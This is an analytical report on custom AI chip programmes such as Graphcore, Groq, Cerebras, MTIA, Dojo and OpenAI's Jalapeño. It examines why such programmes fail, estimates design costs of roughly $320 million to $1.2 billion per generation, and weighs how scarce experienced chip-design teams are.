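Graphcore, founded in Bristol in 2016, wanted to sell a chip that kept its data in SRAM as an alternative to the GPU. It raised about $700 million, and its investors valued it at $2.8 billion in December 2020. In 2022 it lost about $205 million before tax on revenue of $2.7 million. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought it in July 2024 for an undisclosed price, which press reports put at about $600 million. Graphcore had so little revenue that SoftBank must have been paying for its engineers and technology, and it has been hiring since the sale.

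Groq started in the same year with a similar bet on SRAM. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, had worked on Google's first TPU. Groq sold few chips and moved towards selling tokens from its cloud. In September 2025 investors valued it at $6.9 billion. Three months later Nvidia agreed to the $20 billion deal, nearly three times that figure. The deal gave Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, and Ross and other senior staff moved to Nvidia. Groq remains a company and still runs its cloud. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia would make Groq part of its CUDA software system, so Groq's chips could reach far more customers than the start-up ever did.

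Cerebras sells computers built around its wafer-sized chip. It applied to float on the stock market in September 2024, when a single customer, the Abu Dhabi company G42, provided 87% of its revenue, and withdrew the application a year later. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras through 2028, reportedly for more than $10 billion. That is roughly 30,000 wafers at about 25 kilowatts each. Unlike the buyers of Rivos, Graphcore and Groq, OpenAI is paying for the output of the chips. Cerebras revived its flotation in 2026.

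Two newer companies, Etched and MatX, are designing chips only for language models. Etched raised $120 million in 2024 for Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers, the kind of model behind nearly all current chatbots. MatX raised about $500 million in early 2026. Both can expect more interest from buyers than Graphcore had, but it is too early to judge either.

| Programme | Chips in volume? | What the money bought |
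|---|---|---|
| Tesla Dojo | No | Tesla's own research and small deployments |
| Meta MTIA | Yes, mainly for recommendations | Rivos: engineers and technology |
| Microsoft Maia | Unclear | In-house development |
| Intel Nervana | No | A team and a design, later dropped |
| Intel Gaudi | Yes, but well below target | A company with working chips |
| Graphcore | No | Engineers and technology |
| Groq | Modest, largely in its own cloud | A licence and senior staff |
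| Cerebras | Growing, largely for OpenAI | Computing from its chips |

### Testing the explanations

A common argument for custom chips is that they avoid Nvidia's high profit margin, but design partners charge margins too. Dwarkesh Patel put it to Huang that a custom chip could be up to 70% worse than Nvidia's and still be worthwhile, because Nvidia's margin is about 70%. Huang replied that design partners such as Broadcom have margins of about 65%. If a chip costs $3,000 to make, it sells for $10,000 at a 70% margin and about $8,570 at 65%, so the buyer saves 14%. If the custom chip is also 14% slower, that saving is gone, even before the buyer pays for design work. Patel's figure would hold only for a company that paid no margin to anyone.

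Huang has an interest in making his competitors' margins look high, and SemiAnalysis describes Broadcom's as lower than Nvidia's but still high. At a 50% margin, for example, the same chip would sell for $6,000, and the buyer would save 40%. Even so, Shan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of Meta's and Microsoft's programmes, which lag behind even though both companies could avoid Nvidia's margin just as OpenAI can and have been trying for much longer. That judgement is harsh on MTIA as a recommendation chip but fair for language models. If saving the margin were enough, both companies would be running their chatbots mostly on their own chips by now.

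Dojo, Maia 200 and Gaudi 3 all came out late or behind Nvidia's best chips. But Trainium3 and Ironwood have enormous orders, even though Trainium3 is behind Rubin and Ironwood only roughly matches the B200. A chip that is a generation behind can still be useful to an owner who gets it cheaply. It is much harder to sell to outside customers, who would have to rewrite their software to use a slower chip. Lateness therefore explains more about Gaudi, which Intel sells to others, than about Maia, which Microsoft uses itself.

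Weak software is a good explanation for Gaudi and Amazon's first Trainium, and part of the explanation for Olympus. It doesn't explain Dojo well, since Tesla's engineers wrote the software for a handful of their own models. Software matters most when many customers with different programs have to switch to a new chip. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this problem by writing their own software.

**Graphcore and Intel had no guaranteed user** for their chips, and Cerebras and Groq did not prosper until a much larger company wanted their technology. Tesla, Meta and Microsoft all had huge workloads of their own, but that was not enough, because the internal user also has to be committed to the chip. Tesla's AI teams could always have more Nvidia GPUs, and many of the models that Microsoft serves came from OpenAI, which developed them on GPUs.

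MTIA worked for recommendation, where Meta's teams did commit to it. Meta's language-model researchers seem to have had less say over hardware. Ma and colleagues report that Meta ordered a special version of Nvidia's GB200 rack with twice as many ordinary processors per GPU, because recommendation models need them. The rack cost 14% more to own and run than the standard one, and the language-model researchers had no use for the extra processors.

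**Some companies designed for the wrong workload, partly through bad luck.** Meta designed for recommendations, and Microsoft finished much of its first chip before the language-model boom. Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras all bet on SRAM, which looked like a mistake while customers wanted the cheapest possible tokens. Graphcore sold itself in 2024. By late 2025, coding agents had created demand for very fast answers, and Nvidia wanted an SRAM-based design too. Groq's technology differed from Graphcore's in many ways, but Groq also had 17 more months for the market to change.

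**Losing key people.** Departures contributed to the trouble at Tesla, Microsoft and Meta, but it's hard to say how much, because good engineers also leave projects that are already failing. Tesla's Dojo survived the loss of its first leader, and its second-generation chip reached production 20 months later. At Rivos, Meta cancelled Olympus before the layoffs, so the loss of engineers cannot have caused that first failure, though it made Phoebe's position worse.

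**Executives changed strategy.** They stopped Dojo, Nervana, Olympus and Falcon Shores, but most of those decisions followed another problem, such as a better design being available to buy or software that wasn't ready. Meta is the best example of changing strategy as a cause in its own right. According to Ma and colleagues, its employees say that priorities changed faster than anyone can design a chip, and that suppliers gave Meta's projects lower priority because it cancelled so often.

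The usual explanations leave out ambition. Dojo and Olympus combined an unfamiliar processor core with very aggressive packaging, whereas Google and OpenAI limited their first chips to inference. Shan and colleagues credit OpenAI's success partly to pragmatic design decisions. Cerebras shows that an extremely ambitious first design can work, but the company needed about a decade and a great deal of investors' money to find a customer the size of OpenAI.

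Umesh Padval, a semiconductor investor, told The Information that companies need to build several chips before they get good at it. Most programmes fit this pattern. Google and Amazon improved by continuing after weak or narrow early chips, as did Meta's MTIA programme in recommendation work, while Tesla and Intel repeatedly started over. OpenAI's Jalapeño is the exception so far, partly because OpenAI hired people who had already made chips elsewhere.

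A committed user and a steady plan therefore seem to matter more than any single technical choice. This judgement is imprecise because it rests on about a dozen cases, most of which had several problems at once.

### Cancelled chips and the success rate

The public record makes custom chips look more successful than they are, because companies announce chips that work but rarely announce cancellations. Meta's March 2026 account of MTIA describes six chips, all deployed or scheduled, and mentions no failures. The public knows about Olympus and the cancelled inference chip only because employees talked to reporters. Molla noted in *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip* that Meta's announcement came just weeks after the report about Olympus.

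Secret cancellations could make chip projects look much more successful than they are. In an invented example, companies start 20 projects, cancel eight in secret and announce the other 12, of which six reach volume production. An outsider would count six successes out of 12, or 50%, when the real rate is 30%. Nobody outside the industry can know the real numbers. Broadcom and TSMC probably know the most, but they don't publish their customers' cancellations.

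Renaming also makes it harder to tell whether a chip programme failed. Musk said that Dojo 3 "arguably lives on" as a board full of AI6 chips, and later used the name for a different project. A company can describe almost any cancelled chip as a step towards the next one. The sale of a start-up can also make its chips look more successful than they were, as Groq's investors did extremely well although the company had sold few chips.

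Secrecy can also hide successes. Google used its first TPU for about a year before announcing it. But companies have reasons not to hide a working chip for long, since they want to recruit engineers, attract cloud customers or push Nvidia to lower its prices. The overall bias is therefore very likely towards overstating success.

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel to look at the number of cancelled ASICs, though he gave no figure and has an obvious interest in the answer. Nvidia itself began as one of about 60 firms making 3D graphics chips, with an architecture he calls "precisely wrong". He says anyone listing the firms most likely to fail would have put Nvidia first. A lab that studies only today's successful programmes will have difficulty telling good decisions from good luck.

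## What does it cost to design an AI chip?

One generation of a large AI chip costs a lab somewhere between $300 million and $1.2 billion before the lab has any chips it can use. The best-known estimate is from February 2025, when Reuters' *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year* reported that one version of an ambitious chip could cost $500 million, and that software and peripherals could double that. Its sources were unnamed people who know chip budgets. In April 2026, Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (Cherney and Seetharaman, 2026) again gave roughly $500 million. Both reports may have relied on the same people, so the second figure adds little support to the first.

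These figures are design costs, which a company pays once, however many chips it makes. Labs keep their chip budgets secret, so anyone who wants an itemised breakdown has to piece it together, mostly from sources with a commercial interest.

### The bill, item by item

The first cost is the lab's own engineers. Reuters counted 40 people on OpenAI's chip team in early 2025 and thought that a programme like Google's or Amazon's would take hundreds. Live in the Future's *OpenAI Designed Jalapeño in 9 Months. Google Took 3 Years for TPU* puts the full cost of an engineer at $500,000 a year, which is one website's guess but a reasonable one for experienced American engineers. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast, so a lab should expect to pay its engineers for about two years. Fifty engineers would then cost $50 million, and 300 would cost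 $300 million.

The engineers need design software from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, and emulators, which are large machines that imitate the unfinished chip so that it can run real programs. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?*, an executive at the chip company Achronix estimated that updated tools add about 25% to the licence bill with each generation. A director at Ansys, which sells such tools, said the tools never determine a chip's economics. Neither gave a price, so $10–50 million is only a rough allowance for the software and emulators.

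Companies license many standard blocks, such as the HBM interface, instead of designing them. An Arm executive told Semiconductor Engineering that one customer had saved 80 engineer-years on a large data-centre chip by building on Arm's designs. At $500,000 per engineer-year, that is $40 million. Arm sells such designs and surely picked a flattering example, so $40 million is a sensible upper limit for the cost of the licences. A lab that works with Broadcom may get many of these blocks as part of Broadcom's fee.

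The estimate of that fee is the least reliable of the large numbers. Live in the Future puts it at $100–200 million for a chip of this size and cites no source. The same article prices a tape-out at $200–350 million, roughly ten times what better sources report, so its other figures are suspect too. A partner can also charge less up front and earn the difference on each finished chip.

The cost of masks is much better documented. A modern chip needs more than 60 printed layers, each with its own mask, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*. In 2022 that article put a full set at just over $1 million for the 28-nanometre process, more than $10 million at 7 nanometres, and close to $40 million at 3 nanometres. HCLTech's *Generative AI and custom silicon* gives more than $20 million for a 3-nanometre set, though HCLTech sells design services and benefits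 if mistakes look expensive. Reiner Pope of MatX told both John Collison and Dwarkesh Patel that a whole tape-out costs $30 million. A range of $20–40 million covers the 3-nanometre estimates and Pope's figure.

Test chips are cheap by comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* reports an estimate of $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer, about 50% more than a 3-nanometre wafer, which would therefore cost about $20,000. A wafer holds about 60 dies of the maximum size. If half of them work, the thousand or so chips that Pope would make for testing need 33 of the 3-nanometre wafers, which would cost about $700,000. The processor die is about a seventh of the component cost of an AI chip, according to the research group Epoch AI, so the thousand finished packages would cost about $5 million.

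There is little evidence on the cost of the remaining hardware work. Live in the Future allows $50 million to develop the package and the tests. No public source gives a cost for designing racks and networks, so an allowance of $20–100 million is a guess.

Software has the widest range of cost estimates. Pope says that a lab with a $10 billion cluster would do well to hire 50 of the best programmers to optimise its kernels. At the same salary as before, they would cost $50 million over two years. Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) attributes $314 million of the $725 million to software. A lab's software cost should usually be lower than that, because it only has to support its own few models.

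### How often does the first chip work?

Siemens, which sells verification software, asks chip engineers every two years whether their first silicon was good enough for production. The share who said yes fell from around 30% to 24%, and then to 14% in 2024, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts it at 5%.

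Pope's estimate is much higher. He says companies manage to use their first tape-out for production about half the time.

The 5% is a rough estimate. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) covers 320 people who work on this kind of chip, so 5% is about 16 of them. Siemens also changed how it recruits participants in 2024, which makes the long decline from 30% hard to interpret, although the 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method. Siemens also has an interest in showing that companies verify too little. Pope's figure is weak too, because it was an offhand remark and his company had not yet taped out a chip.

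A larger problem is that a second stepping doesn't always mean the first one failed. Semiconductor Engineering reports that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four steppings. Jalapeño's first version works, for example, but the chip would still count as a miss in a survey like Siemens's if OpenAI mass-produces the more efficient B0 version.

AI accelerators should also be somewhat easier to get right than most large chips, because they repeat a few simple blocks many times. But Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* finds that the decline in first-silicon success is especially pronounced among companies that used to buy their chips and now design them. It gives no separate figure for this group, which includes the AI labs. It argues that this is partly because these companies treat verification as overhead, when it should take 60–70% of the engineering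 effort. A lab designing its first chip should therefore budget for at least two steppings.

The cost of a second stepping depends on where the mistake is. Pope says new masks cost about $100,000 if engineers can fix the mistake by changing only the metal wiring. That looks low, because a $30 million set of 60 masks averages $500,000 per mask, so $100,000 would cover only one or two of the cheapest layers. A budget of $5 million is safer. If the mistake is in the transistors, the company may have to pay for the whole set again.

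Waiting for the first chips after tape-out can cost more than the masks. Pope says the wait is four or five months, and Reuters says it is about six. A team of 300 engineers costs about $60 million over five months, though some of them can work on the next chip in the meantime if the company is planning one.

Repeated mistakes can delay a chip much longer. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel's Ice Lake server chip needed six revisions and went on sale 28 months after engineers first powered it on. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had reached 12 revisions by mid-2022 and was still not ready to ship in volume. Nvidia often releases a product less than a year after getting the first chips back from the factory.

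### Adding it up

The low column below assumes a small, experienced team and a minor fix. The high column assumes a large team, a lot of new software and a complete second set of masks after a five-month delay.

| Item | Low, $ million | High, $ million | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's hardware engineers | 50 | 300 | Reported team sizes, guessed pay |
| Design software and emulators | 10 | 50 | Guess |
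| Bought-in circuit blocks | 10 | 40 | One seller's example |
| Design partner's fee | 100 | 200 | One unsourced estimate |
| Masks | 20 | 40 | Several sources roughly agree |
| Prototype chips | 5 | 5 | Worked out from wafer prices |
| Packaging and test development | 50 | 50 | One unsourced estimate |
| Rack and network design | 20 | 100 | Guess |
| Software for the chip | 50 | 300 | A start-up founder and a consultancy |
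| Second attempt | 5 | 100 | Masks, plus salaries in the high case |
| Total | 320 | 1,185 | |

The $500 million to $1 billion that Reuters reported falls well within these totals. This is somewhat reassuring, but several of the inputs are so weak that the true range could be wider.

Most of the money pays for people. The lab's own hardware and software staff and the design partner's fee, which is mostly for engineers' time, make up about two-thirds of both totals. The first set of masks is only 3–6%, though it gets a lot of attention because the company pays for it all at once.

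### Why the published estimates disagree

Estimates for a single advanced chip run from $50 million to more than $700 million, with the highest coming from IBS. *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (VBsemi, 2022) repeats figures that executives of the chip company Marvell had shown to analysts. These probably come from IBS too, since the 2-nanometre figure is within $1 million of the IBS figure Shilov reports. Marvell designs custom chips for other companies, so it benefits if customers think designing a chip alone is prohibitively expensive.

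Semiconductor Engineering compared two older sets of IBS estimates, and IBS's figures for the same process tend to fall as the process ages:

| Process | IBS, 2014 | IBS, 2018 | Marvell's figures, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $85m | $51m | $43m |
| 16/14 nm | $310m | $106m | – |
| 7 nm | – | – | $249m |
| 5 nm | – | $542m | $449m |
| 3 nm | – | – | $581m |
| 2 nm | – | – | $724m |

This could mean that IBS's first estimates are too high, or that a process gets cheaper to design for once other companies have worked out its problems. Either way, a company starting a 3-nanometre design today should expect to pay less than the 2022 figure. Semiconductor Engineering cut the 5-nanometre estimate by about half to allow for this effect, and the same cut would lower the 3-nanometre estimate to roughly $300 million.

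The bigger problem is that IBS's estimates, according to Shilov, assume a fairly large chip from a company that owns no existing designs and develops everything itself, which hardly any company does. Start-ups license what they can, while established companies reuse circuits and code from their previous chips. Semiconductor Engineering concludes that no chip has ever cost as much as the published numbers, but that they are the right order of magnitude for the most advanced designs.

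Start-ups report much smaller sums. SemiAnalysis says it worked with several that built 7-nanometre chips for $50–75 million, including software and tape-out. Innovium, which made chips for network switches, reportedly spent $150 million on its first. Pope roughly estimates that producing a chip in small volumes costs $100 million. That is plausible next to the 7-nanometre figures, since 3-nanometre masks alone would add $10–30 million. A low estimate also goes against his interest, because he wants labs to buy MatX's chips rather than design their own.

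A $100 million budget pays for a prototype or, at most, a small batch of chips. MatX raised between $105 million and $125 million before February 2026, and with that it grew to about 100 people and got within a year of its planned tape-out. It then raised another $500 million. Sacra's *MatX* says the new money pays for the move from design to manufacturing, and Pope says it is for building up production and supply. The $500 million equals Reuters's figure for designing a chip, but it isn't another estimate of design cost, because much of it will go on things a design budget leaves out, such as reserving manufacturing capacity.

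A lab has to get thousands of chips running together reliably in racks, with software good enough for paying customers. This work is a large part of the gap between Pope's $100 million and the $1 billion that Reuters reported as the upper end.

### Paying for a series

A lab usually has to design more than one chip, because Nvidia keeps replacing the GPUs that the lab's chips have to beat. If each generation takes about two years to design and costs what the table suggests, a lab that releases a chip every two years spends $160–590 million a year. A lab that releases one every year has two generations in design at any time and spends $320 million to $1.2 billion a year. Over six years, the two-year schedule produces three chips for $1–3.6 billion, and the one-year schedule produces six for $1.9–7.1 billion.

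Later generations of a chip can reuse much of the earlier design. Innovium, for example, raised $402 million in all and still had $145 million when Marvell bought it in 2021, by which time it had reached its third generation. Its investors had therefore paid about $86 million per generation, although sales must have covered some of the cost too. But other costs are rising. Marvell's figures are 25% higher for 2 nanometres than for 3, and Digital Today reports that the contract prices of outside design firms are going up as packaging becomes more complicated. It is crude but reasonable to assume that these increases cancel out the savings from reuse.

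These are small sums for the companies involved. Pope says the leading labs are buying clusters with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips and want to deploy them within about a year. For a lab that spends $20 billion a year, designing a new chip every year would add 2–6% to that. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud, according to Webull, and a new chip every year would cost 3–12% of the average annual payment. Microsoft expected to make $190 billion of capital investments in its 2026 financial year, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, and the high estimate for a new chip every year is 0.6% of that.

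Pope objects that if five labs each design a chip, they pay for much of the same work five times, whereas one supplier selling to all five could spend five times as much on a single design. MatX is in that business, but the argument also describes Nvidia's position. Shilov says large chip companies can spend billions of dollars on a new platform, and Nvidia spreads its design costs over far more chips than any lab will use. A lab with a $500 million budget has to make up the difference by designing for a narrower job.

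Anthropic's behaviour suggests that design cost is not what holds a lab back. In April 2026 it had neither a chosen design nor a dedicated chip team, according to Cherney and Seetharaman. By August it had considered buying MatX for about $7 billion, though Sacra says the talks ended without a deal. That price is about six times the high estimate for designing a chip, and MatX had not yet taped one out. The extra money would have bought an experienced team and nearly four years of its work.

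## How many people does it take, and how rare are they?

A lab can manage with a few dozen hardware engineers of its own if some of them have built accelerators before and a design partner supplies the rest. OpenAI had about 40 people on its chip team in the year it taped out Jalapeño, and Broadcom did much of the work. Nvidia has about 45,000 employees, but it makes far more than one chip, so its headcount doesn't show how many people one chip takes. Engineers who have built accelerators are scarce, though a rich lab can usually hire them from other employers.

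### Which jobs can a lab buy?

A chip programme needs roughly these specialists:

| Job | The work | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Architects | Choose the mix of arithmetic, memory and links, and predict how fast models will run | The lab |
| Logic designers | Write the code that specifies every circuit | The lab for the distinctive parts, the partner for standard blocks |
| Verification engineers | Look for mistakes in that code before tape-out | Both |
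| Physical designers | Place the transistors and wires | Usually the partner |
| Packaging engineers | Mount the die and its HBM in one package | The partner and the foundry |
| Power and signal specialists | Keep voltages steady and fast signals readable | The partner and the system builder |
| Board, rack and cooling engineers | Turn packages into machines that fit a data centre | The system builder |
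| Compiler and kernel engineers | Write the software that runs models on the chip | The lab |
| Supply-chain staff | Reserve foundry, memory and packaging capacity | The partner at first |

A lab has to design the chip architecture and write the kernels itself because both depend on knowing its models. Most leading labs stopped publishing their model designs at the end of 2022. In Frontier Systems' *Reiner Pope of MatX*, Pope says a chip company outside the labs gets its most specific information from papers by DeepSeek and other open labs. He calls this a real disadvantage against Google, which employs both chip designers and model builders.

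In *Designing AI Chips From First Principles for LLMs*, Pope told Sekar and Lyons that labs have about 50 to 100 people supporting each kind of chip they use, writing kernels and sometimes compilers and debugging tools. MatX can provide the compiler and the tools, but he expects customers to finish the kernels themselves to avoid revealing how their models work. A lab that adds its own chip to its Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs therefore needs another group of this size, which could be larger than its hardware team.

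Architecture takes few people. Pope says the main task is to divide a fixed area of silicon among arithmetic, memory and wiring, and that a spreadsheet or a simple Python program can predict the results quite well. But an architectural mistake is very expensive, because every chip in the fleet will have it.

Verification takes the most people. If Siemens is right that it should be 60–70% of the engineering effort, about 200 people on a team of 300 hardware engineers would check the work of the other 100. Verification engineers run the design in simulation and then load it onto an FPGA, a chip that can imitate other chips. They also use formal verification, which covers every possible combination of conditions instead of a sample. Anthropic was looking for verification experts and processor designers when it confirmed its chip plans in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors,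 Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026).

The partner does much more than layout. Broadcom supplies the parts of a chip that move data on and off it quickly, and OpenAI secured manufacturing capacity at TSMC through Broadcom, according to The Star's *OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024). The drawback is that the lab comes to depend on its partner. AlphaStreet's *Broadcom targets long term growth on hyperscaler deals and AI chip demand* describes programmes that last several generations and become expensive to move elsewhere. Meta bought Rivos partly to reduce that dependence.

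### Comparing team sizes

The published numbers differ by a factor of 3,000:

| Organisation | People | When | Who the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | November 2026 | Chip team |
| OpenAI | About 20 | October 2024 | Chip team |
| OpenAI | About 40 | February 2025 | Chip team |
| MatX | Just over 100 | Spring 2026 | Whole company, including software and model research |
| Etched | More than 400 | Undated | Engineers for chips, racks, software and manufacturing |
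| Rivos | About 450 | 2025 | Whole company when Meta bought it |
| Google or Amazon | Hundreds | February 2025 | Engineers OpenAI would need for an equally broad programme |
| Nvidia | About 45,000 | January 2026 | Whole company |

The figure for Google and Amazon is the vaguest in the table because its source, Reuters, gave no exact size for either group. The Etched figure is the company's own, from *Frontier Inference Clusters*. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI signs $10B chip deal with Broadcom* (2025) still put OpenAI's team at about 40 in September 2025, two months before tape-out. It may have been repeating the February number, so the team could have been larger by then.

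Most of the labour in Jalapeño was probably Broadcom's, or went into circuits that Broadcom had designed for earlier chips. For a rough estimate of OpenAI's share, suppose its team grew steadily from nobody in July 2024 to 20 people in October and 40 in February 2025, then stayed at 40 until the November tape-out. That adds up to about 43 engineer-years. One of Arm's customers reportedly saved 80 engineer-years on a data-centre chip just by licensing existing designs. Even if OpenAI's real total were twice the estimate, it would only be about as large as that saving. Charlie Kawwas, Broadcom's president, has said that more than 13,000 of his 15,000 employees are engineers, but how many of them worked on Jalapeño isn't public.

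Suppose two companies each design a chip that takes 300 engineers. One employs all 300, while the other employs 60 and pays a partner for the work of the other 240. Newspapers would report that the second company had built its chip with a team a fifth of the size, although both chips took the same amount of labour. OpenAI's 40 and Anthropic's 15 likewise leave out partners' engineers. MatX's 100 is closer to a full count because the company does its own logic design, verification and physical design, but it designs its racks with a partner and buys the same power supplies, cooling and cables as everyone else.

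Nvidia's headcount, by contrast, overstates how many people a lab would need. Its 45,000 people (Gairola, 2026, *Jensen Huang Has No Fear Of Custom Chips From Tech Giants*) also make ordinary processors, network switches and software for thousands of outside customers. Pope, a competitor, guesses that 10,000 to 20,000 people at Nvidia work on comparable products, but even that number includes a lot of work that a lab making one chip for its own models can skip.

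### The argument from rare expertise

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that new chip programmes lack skilled teams. When an analyst on the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) asked whether he had changed his mind about custom chips, Huang replied that a company competes against teams, and "there just aren't that many teams in the world" that are extraordinary at building such complicated things. He added that Nvidia's job had grown from building one GPU at a time a few years earlier to building whole racks and three kinds of switch.

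The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Few people have led a large accelerator from a blank page to volume production.
2. They learned the necessary judgement by doing it.
3. A serious mistake costs about a year, so a new team can't learn by trial and error in the time it has.
4. Therefore money alone cannot create a capable team quickly.

Few people have done this. Outside China, only Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Meta have clearly put AI accelerators into use in very large numbers, and only a few people at each can have been in charge.

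The claim about learning by doing is truer of some skills than others. Pope came to chip design from software, where he made programs faster by studying how long each processor instruction took. He studied chips in a similar way by reading the gate library, which lists the basic circuits with the area and power of each. He says it is short enough to memorise. So a good performance programmer can learn architecture fairly quickly. But Pope learned it at Google, alongside people who were already making TPUs. He has not yet manufactured a chip in volume, and he says that is one of the hardest parts of the job.

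A year is a fair average for the delay a mistake causes. Making new masks and waiting for new chips takes about five months, while a chip designed for the wrong kind of model can't be fixed until the next generation, about two years later.

The conclusion holds much better for the whole industry than for a single lab, because a lab can use money to hire experienced engineers from other companies, even though the industry can't quickly produce more of them. If five labs want the same hundred people, the highest bidders get them, and the total grows only as younger engineers finish chips of their own.

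Huang has also made a weaker version of the argument, based on budgets. At the end of January 2026 he told reporters that Nvidia spends about $20 billion a year on research and development, and that anyone building something better would need a similar engineering budget, which he called "very rare". Microsoft's capital spending is more than nine times that amount, so a few of his customers could afford it. He also suggested that competitors could not keep up with Rubin. Less than seven months later, OpenAI's first chip, built by a far smaller team, beat the first public Rubin results on performance per watt.

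Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO says most custom chip projects would end up getting canceled* quotes Jensen Huang asking why a company would build an ASIC that is no better than the chip it can buy. He doesn't blame a lack of people when custom chips fail.

### Where Google's TPU engineers went

Former Google engineers have leading roles in many of the newer programmes:

| Person | At Google | Afterwards |
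|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Ross | Worked on the first TPU | Founded Groq, then moved to Nvidia |
| Richard Ho | Led TPU work | Lightmatter, then head of hardware at OpenAI |
| Thomas Norrie | Built TPUs | OpenAI's chip team |
| Mike Gunter | TPU architecture | Co-founded MatX |
| Reiner Pope | Software for large models, ideas for later TPUs | Co-founded MatX |
| Amir Salek | Ran the TPU business until 2022 | Anthropic, from August 2026 |
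| Etched's head of software | Built the TPU software team | Etched |

Ho led chip engineering at Lightmatter before joining OpenAI, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI finalizing custom AI chip design ahead of 2026 launch*. Norrie gave the 2020 talk that compared systolic arrays of different sizes. Other people have overstated some of these careers. When an interviewer introduced Pope as a technical lead on the second and third TPUs, Pope said he had only helped with ideas for some later TPUs.

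This pattern is good evidence that labs and investors value the experience, but weaker evidence that the experience makes a chip succeed. For years Google ran the only large AI chip programme outside the GPU makers, so most people with the right background had to come from there. Groq also had a TPU veteran in charge from the start, but sold few chips for nine years.

Google has coped well without them. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026) credits Salek with delivering the first seven generations of TPU. He left in 2022 and the seventh came out in 2025, so others must have finished it, and Google has since announced an eighth. Much of the skill evidently stays with the organisation, in its tools, reusable designs and the deputies who take over. A ten-year programme produces new leaders, but a lab starting today can't wait that long.

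### Buying a whole team

Some companies have bought start-ups instead of recruiting people one at a time. Amazon bought Annapurna for a reported $350 million in 2015 and has kept the group working on one chip after another for more than ten years. This looks like the best bargain of these deals. Meta paid at least $5.5 million per employee for Rivos. In Anthropic's talks with MatX, the price was about $7 billion for just over 100 people, or nearly $70 million each.

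Nvidia's deal with Groq is the most surprising, because Nvidia already had more AI chip engineers than anyone else. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports from Nvidia's annual filing that the company paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year. The $17 billion total is less than the $20 billion in press reports. Nvidia could surely have designed its own chip without HBM, so it probably paid mainly to get one sooner.

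Each of these prices also covered designs, software or a licence, so none is the price of the people alone. The comparison with hiring is still useful because hiring is so much cheaper, as the Rivos purchase showed. Buyers pay the difference for a team that already works together and has a design under way.

Acquiring a chip team often fails after the purchase. Meta laid off about 125 of the Rivos engineers within roughly a year. At the average price per employee, it had paid nearly $700 million for them. Intel bought Nervana's team and dropped the team's chip less than four years later. An acquisition gives a company experienced people immediately, but they are of little use if the company then changes its plans.

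### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

There is little public evidence on what AI chip engineers earn, so the signs of a shortage are mostly indirect. In April 2026 Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that a lack of engineers currently limits chip design. He was speaking about the whole industry, to explain why AI agents would increase the use of design software, and gave no figures. Understaffing and departures also contributed to the problems with Microsoft's Maia and Tesla's Dojo.

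Pope estimates that each chip design costs $100 million. At that price, a lab that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips could afford many designs, each for a narrower job, yet almost every company makes only one or two. He thinks the limit is engineers' attention, because a company can concentrate on only so many designs. This is plausible, though each extra design would also need its own software, and a fleet of different chips is harder to run.

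The shortage seems milder for a famous lab with money. OpenAI doubled its team from 20 to 40 in about four months. Anthropic had no dedicated chip team in April 2026 and had 15 people by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering*. Start-ups can also attract senior people. Etched lists a head of platform who spent 22 years at Nvidia, a head of production who has taken 24 products into manufacturing, including the original iPhone, and an engineer from Broadcom and Intel whose nine chips all shipped on their first stepping. The list is advertising, and Etched has yet to publish an independent test of its chip, but the hires show that experienced people will move.

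Companies also create some of the scarcity themselves through the tools they choose. MatX writes part of its design in BlueSpec, a specialised language for describing circuits. Pope says so few people know it that "we just want to hire all of them". A company using the standard language, Verilog, has far more candidates.

### Is OpenAI a counterexample?

OpenAI's first chip was competitive, although Shan and colleagues say that first-generation chips generally aren't. This looks like a refutation of the argument from rare expertise, especially if OpenAI took less than two years, but whether it did depends on the start date. The 16 months to tape-out are counted from the middle of 2024. In October 2024, ComSoc Techblog's *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024) reported that OpenAI had already been planning a chip for around a year, and Ho had joined by early 2024.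 Counted from the start of planning, tape-out took about 25 months, and working chips came back roughly half a year later.

That is still fast, and it refutes the strong form of the conclusion, because it shows that a rich lab with no history in chips can assemble a capable team within a year or so. But how OpenAI did it supports the premises. It hired Ho and Norrie, who had both built TPUs at Google, and chose as its partner Broadcom, which had been heavily involved in developing the TPU. So although Jalapeño was OpenAI's first chip, it was far from its designers' first. Shan and colleagues credit the result partly to a lot of money and a very strong team.

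A counterexample would be a competitive chip from a team with no accelerator veterans and no experienced partner. The closest case is Google's first TPU, built when hardly anybody had led an AI accelerator project, but it competed against much weaker chips than Rubin.

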